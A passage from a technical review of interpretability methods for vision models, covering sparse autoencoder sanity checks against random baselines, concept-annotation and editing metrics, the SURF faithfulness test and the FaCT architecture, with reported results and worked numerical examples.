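Contributions of (5, 1) and (−1, 1) add up to a prediction of (4, 2), and their scores are 1.1 and −0.1. The scores always add up to 1, and a negative score means that a layer's contribution partly cancels those of the other layers. For patch tokens, most of the prediction came from the layer itself, while for the class token it drew on many earlier layers. Keeping only the four highest-scoring of the 12 layers in the final representation preserved CLIP's accuracy, and removing the highest-scoring layer reduced it substantially.

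When the transcoders replaced the real feed-forward networks, accuracy held up best in the later layers or when only the class token was affected, and in some cases it improved. An improvement shows that the replacement behaves differently from the original, so an accurate explanation of the transcoder may not be accurate for CLIP. The transcoder can also predict a late output directly from early features when the real network builds it up over several layers. It also doesn't explain how attention moves information between patches.

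### How features form during training

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) apply the method to networks that are still learning. They save the network at many points in training and, at each point, train a separate autoencoder on each layer's class tokens. To find the same feature in another layer or at another stage of training, they use rank correlation to compare which images activate it. They do this both by applying the original autoencoder to the other layer or stage and by finding the best match in the autoencoder trained there. They use the higher correlation, because the feature may have changed direction or the second autoencoder may have failed to find it.

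Early in training, features often moved between layers, more often toward the input than away from it. For example, layers near the input might come to detect a pattern that only deep layers could detect at first. This movement declined as training continued, and features in deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly. Dataset size had little effect on most measurements.

The tracking rule can make weak matches look like a path. Järve and colleagues count a feature as present wherever its similarity is above half of its best match at any other layer or stage, so the threshold is 0.4 for a feature whose best match is 0.8 but only 0.1 for one whose best match is 0.2. Taking the best match among many features also raises the similarity by chance, while differences between autoencoder runs lower it. Training several autoencoders on the same layer and stage would show how much apparent movement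 occurs when the network hasn't changed.

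## Testing concept explanations with random baselines and interventions

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps by randomizing the network's weights and checking whether the maps changed. Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder in a similar way by randomizing either the network that supplies the activations or the autoencoder's own dictionary. If the features score just as well afterward, a good score is no evidence that they reflect what the network learned. The most detailed tests of this kind used language models, so their results may not carry over to vision transformers.

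### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
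- In the second, they did the same but kept the embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input.
- The third was the model as it stood before any training.

The control experiment kept the trained weights but gave every word a new random vector each time it occurred.

To score a feature, a separate language model read the passages that activated it most and wrote a description. It then used only this description to judge whether the words marked in other passages activated the feature. The score is an AUC, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

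A random network can score well because it still responds to the same word similarly each time. An autoencoder can therefore find features for single words, which are easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different words. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, but in the random ones most features kept responding to one word or a few. So the descriptions could be accurate even though the features reflected the text rather than anything the model had learned.

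A random vision transformer would probably also preserve simple properties of a patch, such as its color, so early-layer features for colors and lines would be the first to check. None of the vision studies below trains an autoencoder on a random vision transformer.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random. Their main experiments used one layer of Gemma-2-2B and a dictionary of 73,728 features. They compared full training with three restricted versions:

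- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions stay random, and the autoencoder learns only when to use them.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights compute the feature scores, and the autoencoder learns the directions and the activation thresholds.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives three of their measures for BatchTopK autoencoders. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a property of a text, such as its topic, and guessing would give 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping feature activations changes one fact without changing others, for example whether the model's output can place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French.

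| Version | Variation reproduced | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A language model's descriptions were about as accurate for the soft-frozen version (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

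Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match full training, but they take the best restricted version for each measure, and no single version matches full training on every measure. In 30 comparisons across two language models, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better at reproducing the activations in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

The soft-frozen version is also not fully random, because its directions can still move toward those the autoencoder needs to learn. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction the autoencoder needs, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a needed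 direction. With that limit, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637.

The frozen decoder tests random directions better, and its editing score of 0.554 is clearly lower but far from zero. However, the editing test learns which features to swap and can swap many at once, so it can combine random directions into a useful one. The score therefore doesn't show that changing one random direction would work as well as changing one learned feature, such as the "blue feathers" feature in CLIP.

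Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three found only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations well with mostly wrong directions.

Their only vision test compared trained and random dictionaries for CLIP ViT-B/32 by eye. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They report no scores, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

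### When the measure is at fault

A random baseline that scores well can mean that the autoencoder learned little, or that the measure can't detect what it learned. The attribution tests had a similar problem, since pure noise got the best possible score when researchers judged maps by how much they changed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

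Some evidence supports this reading. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will match almost any topic by chance, which raises the probing score of a random dictionary. Heap and colleagues' measure of spread separated trained models from random ones, so the features differed even where the description scores were the same. They also point out that a random network may preserve real structure from its input, so an autoencoder could be describing that network correctly.

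This defense applies to the autoencoders but not to the conclusions people have drawn from the scores. If trained and random dictionaries score the same on a measure, a high score can't support a claim about learning. A more useful measure would give random dictionaries low scores.

### Matching features to human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for such a measure in vision. They trained autoencoders on the final class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, using bird photographs with 312 labeled attributes and everyday scenes with 80 labeled kinds of object. They then matched features to each label, counting a feature as on or off in each image:

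1. Pick the feature that best agrees with the label.
2. Set aside the labeled images it covers, and pick the feature that best agrees with the rest.
3. Stop after three features, or earlier if another one doesn't improve the match.

The quality of the match is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected images that have the label) and recall (the share of labeled images selected):

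F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose ten birds have striped breasts. A feature that is on for six of them and no other birds has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. If a second feature is on for three of the remaining four and for one bird without a striped breast, the two features together have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.9.

A feature can match a label only because two things often occur together. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They changed one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a striped one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The edit score is

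score = Δ_added − Δ_removed

where each Δ is the average change in whether any feature matched to that attribute is on. If the "striped" features switch on in 50% of pairs and off in 5%, Δ_added is 0.45. If the "plain" features switch off in 40% and on in 10%, Δ_removed is −0.30, and the score is 0.75.

The edit score dropped to almost zero for an untrained dictionary and for random activations, and the matches with labels became clearly worse, but the monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues hardly changed. The untrained dictionary scored better than the trained ones on a measure of how well features preserve which images are similar. Klotz and colleagues averaged the monosemanticity score over all features, which it was not designed for, but their result means that a high average is little evidence of training. The result also supports the defense of sparse autoencoders, because trained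 and random dictionaries did differ on a stricter measure.

Larger dictionaries matched the labels better by chance alone, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained dictionary's score. Even after this correction, a better match didn't guarantee a better edit score. For TopK on CLIP's bird images, the match improved up to 2,048 features, while the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. But their largest dictionary had only 4,096 features, and they trained each one on a single dataset. On the birds, two of the four dictionary types reconstructed test images worse as they grew, a sign of overfitting. The best size could be much larger for a dictionary trained on more varied images.

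A feature also gets no credit in these tests for representing a concept that nobody labeled. One feature matched "sports ball", but its top images were all of tennis, and one of them showed no ball. A coherent "tennis" feature might still score poorly. The edits were also imperfect, since features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same still switched in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes.

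### Scores that disagree with one another

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues adapted the description test to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every cell. A language model read the captions and activations for five images, named the concept, and then predicted the activations in ten other images from their captions. A feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

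Average scores for 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the captions in one of these settings, the score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the predictions depended on the captions' content. For two features, they also asked 16 people to do the task with the images themselves. Over 14 images, people's scores and the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87 is too wide to tell whether the automatic score is a good substitute for people.

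The description score didn't correlate strongly with monosemanticity or any other measure. Only three pairs of measures had correlations beyond ±0.6, and two of those had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. They conclude that no single measure is enough to show that features are interpretable.

The low scores are harder to interpret. The standard autoencoders activated about half of their features on each patch, and the TopK ones about 20%, so neither was very sparse. A third type activated less than 1% of its features and had the highest description scores on the ImageNet photographs. Captions also lose information, so a feature for a particular curve of a bird's bill could be coherent and still score near zero if the captioning model wrote only "brown feathers".

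### Editing a feature and rebuilding the image

Top-activating images can leave a feature's meaning open even when they all look alike. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, give an example of two features that respond to nearly the same birds and regions. One represents whether a pattern is present, and the other how dense it is. To tell such features apart, the researchers edit them and turn the result back into a picture:

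1. Find the patches that hold at least 80% of the feature's total activation in an image.
2. Move their tokens along the feature's direction, as Stevens and colleagues did, to weaken or strengthen the feature.
3. Run the last layer, and use a separately trained decoder to turn the patch tokens into an image.
4. Compare the pictures with the feature weakened and strengthened.

They tested whether these pictures help to predict what a feature responds to. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, saw different kinds of evidence about a feature and chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would give 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for features of DINOv3:

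| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written description | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and edited pictures | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding edited pictures to the top images raised scores by one or two points for birds and cars but lowered them on ImageNet. Adding ordinary photographs with low activation helped much more and requires no editing or decoder. The comparison didn't test edited pictures alone, so it doesn't show whether they could replace the top images. Written descriptions from the same language model did worse than the top images alone on all three datasets, so putting a feature into words loses information that the images show.

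The judge in this experiment was a language model, and people might benefit more or less from the edited pictures. Part of a visible change may come from the decoder rather than the feature, because the decoder learned to produce plausible images. The table has no results for edits along random directions, which would show how large that part is.

### Reproducing the model's output

A feature can have a clear meaning and still play little part in the prediction. Kumar and Ahuja test the whole explanation by checking whether its concepts and their importances are enough to reproduce the output. They work at the last layer, where the model itself computes each logit as a weighted sum. Their test, called SURF, computes

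ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · cᵢₖ

for class i, where cᵢₖ measures how much of concept k the image contains and αᵢₖ is the concept's importance. If two concepts have amounts of 3 and 0.5 and importances of 2 and 1, the reconstructed logit is 6.5. Kumar and Ahuja keep the formula this simple because a reader has to combine the concepts in much the same way to get from the explanation to the prediction.

SURF reports the average error of the logits over all classes, and half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the explanation's. If the model gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the second error is 0.2.

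SURF was first checked on explanations of known quality. Its probability error was 0 for a perfect explanation, the model's own class weights. The error rose to 0.862 when the importances were randomized, and to 0.883 when the concepts were randomized too. The reconstruction test from ICE, an earlier concept method, gave a perfect score even with random importances because it doesn't use them. One version of the ConceptSHAP test gave fully random concepts a lower error (0.125) than the perfect explanation (0.865), because its extra network had learned to compensate for the random concepts.

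They then scored seven methods with five concepts per class on a ResNet-50 that recognizes 101 kinds of object. The first row of the table comes from their check with random concepts on the same kind of network:

| Explanation | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random concepts and importances | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
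| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. Four of them had logit errors no lower than those of random concepts. One reason they give is that most methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts fit other images badly. MCD and HU-MCD do better partly because each of their concepts is a group of directions rather than a single direction.

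This verdict may be too harsh on CRAFT. Its reconstruction picked the right class for 90.6% of images, yet its probabilities were about as wrong as random ones. That can happen when the reconstructed logits are in a sensible order at the top but too close together. Multiplying all the importances by the same large number could then reduce the error without changing the concepts' relative importance. CRAFT's importances are also shares of variation, which have no sign, and Fel and colleagues didn't design them as weights in a sum. SURF correctly shows that they can't serve as such weights, but they might still rank the concepts usefully.

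Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks. The benchmark's only vision transformer estimated people's ages. Estimates based on the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction differed from the transformer's own by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO. CRAFT and ICE couldn't be used on this model because its activations included negative numbers. SURF doesn't apply to earlier layers, where the path to the logits is not a simple sum.

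### Concepts that add up to the logit

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed FaCT so that the concepts are part of the model's calculation. It has a sparse autoencoder inside the network, and the later layers receive only the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs from the concepts, so they can't use information that the concepts leave out.

The other layers are B-cos layers, which replace the usual weighted sum and ReLU. With w scaled to length 1, a unit computes

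output = (w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where B is a fixed number, such as 2. The second factor weakens the output when x points away from w. For any one image, that factor is just a number, so the whole network acts as a single matrix multiplied by its input. Each concept then has a definite contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit. In one photograph of a school bus, a "yellow" concept from an early layer supplied 4.3% of the logit.

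Adding the autoencoder to B-cos networks lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. This figure excludes any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers. FaCT also explains only its own predictions, so someone who needs to understand an existing classifier would have to switch models to use it.

Contributions can sum exactly to the output and still differ from the effect of removing each concept. Take B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). The weighted sum is 3, the cosine is 0.6, and the output is 1.8. The first input gets a contribution of 1.8 and the second gets 0, even though removing the second raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. Attribution rules that treat attention weights as constants also miss an input's effect on those weights.

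Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also removed concepts, starting with those that contributed most according to FaCT. The logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by gradients or by Sobol indices, CRAFT's measure of importance. In one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after they removed only a few concepts that contributed to every decision. FaCT's order still did better when they left those concepts in place.

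Because all classes share one dictionary of concepts, FaCT can also help explain a mistake. When it misclassified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, concepts for a ball, jerseys and limbs supported both classes. An attribution map of the same photograph didn't make the confusion clear.

### People's ratings of concepts

In a study of FaCT, 38 volunteers rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how interpretable concepts were. For each concept, they saw the ten images that activated it most, with maps of the pixels responsible. They rated FaCT's concepts as much more interpretable than the individual channels of a B-cos network, in both early and late layers.

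The volunteers also rated concepts without the maps. Adding maps raised the average rating of early-layer concepts by about half a point, and a concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points. However, the published comparison covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without maps. Some of those would have had low ratings by chance, and a different group would probably have rated them higher even without maps.

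These ratings measure how easily people find a meaning in the pictures, which is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. The evidence that FaCT is faithful comes from its design and the removal test. Unlike participants in the husky and wolf experiment with CRAFT, the volunteers didn't have to predict what the model would do, so the study can't show whether the concepts help people anticipate the model's mistakes.
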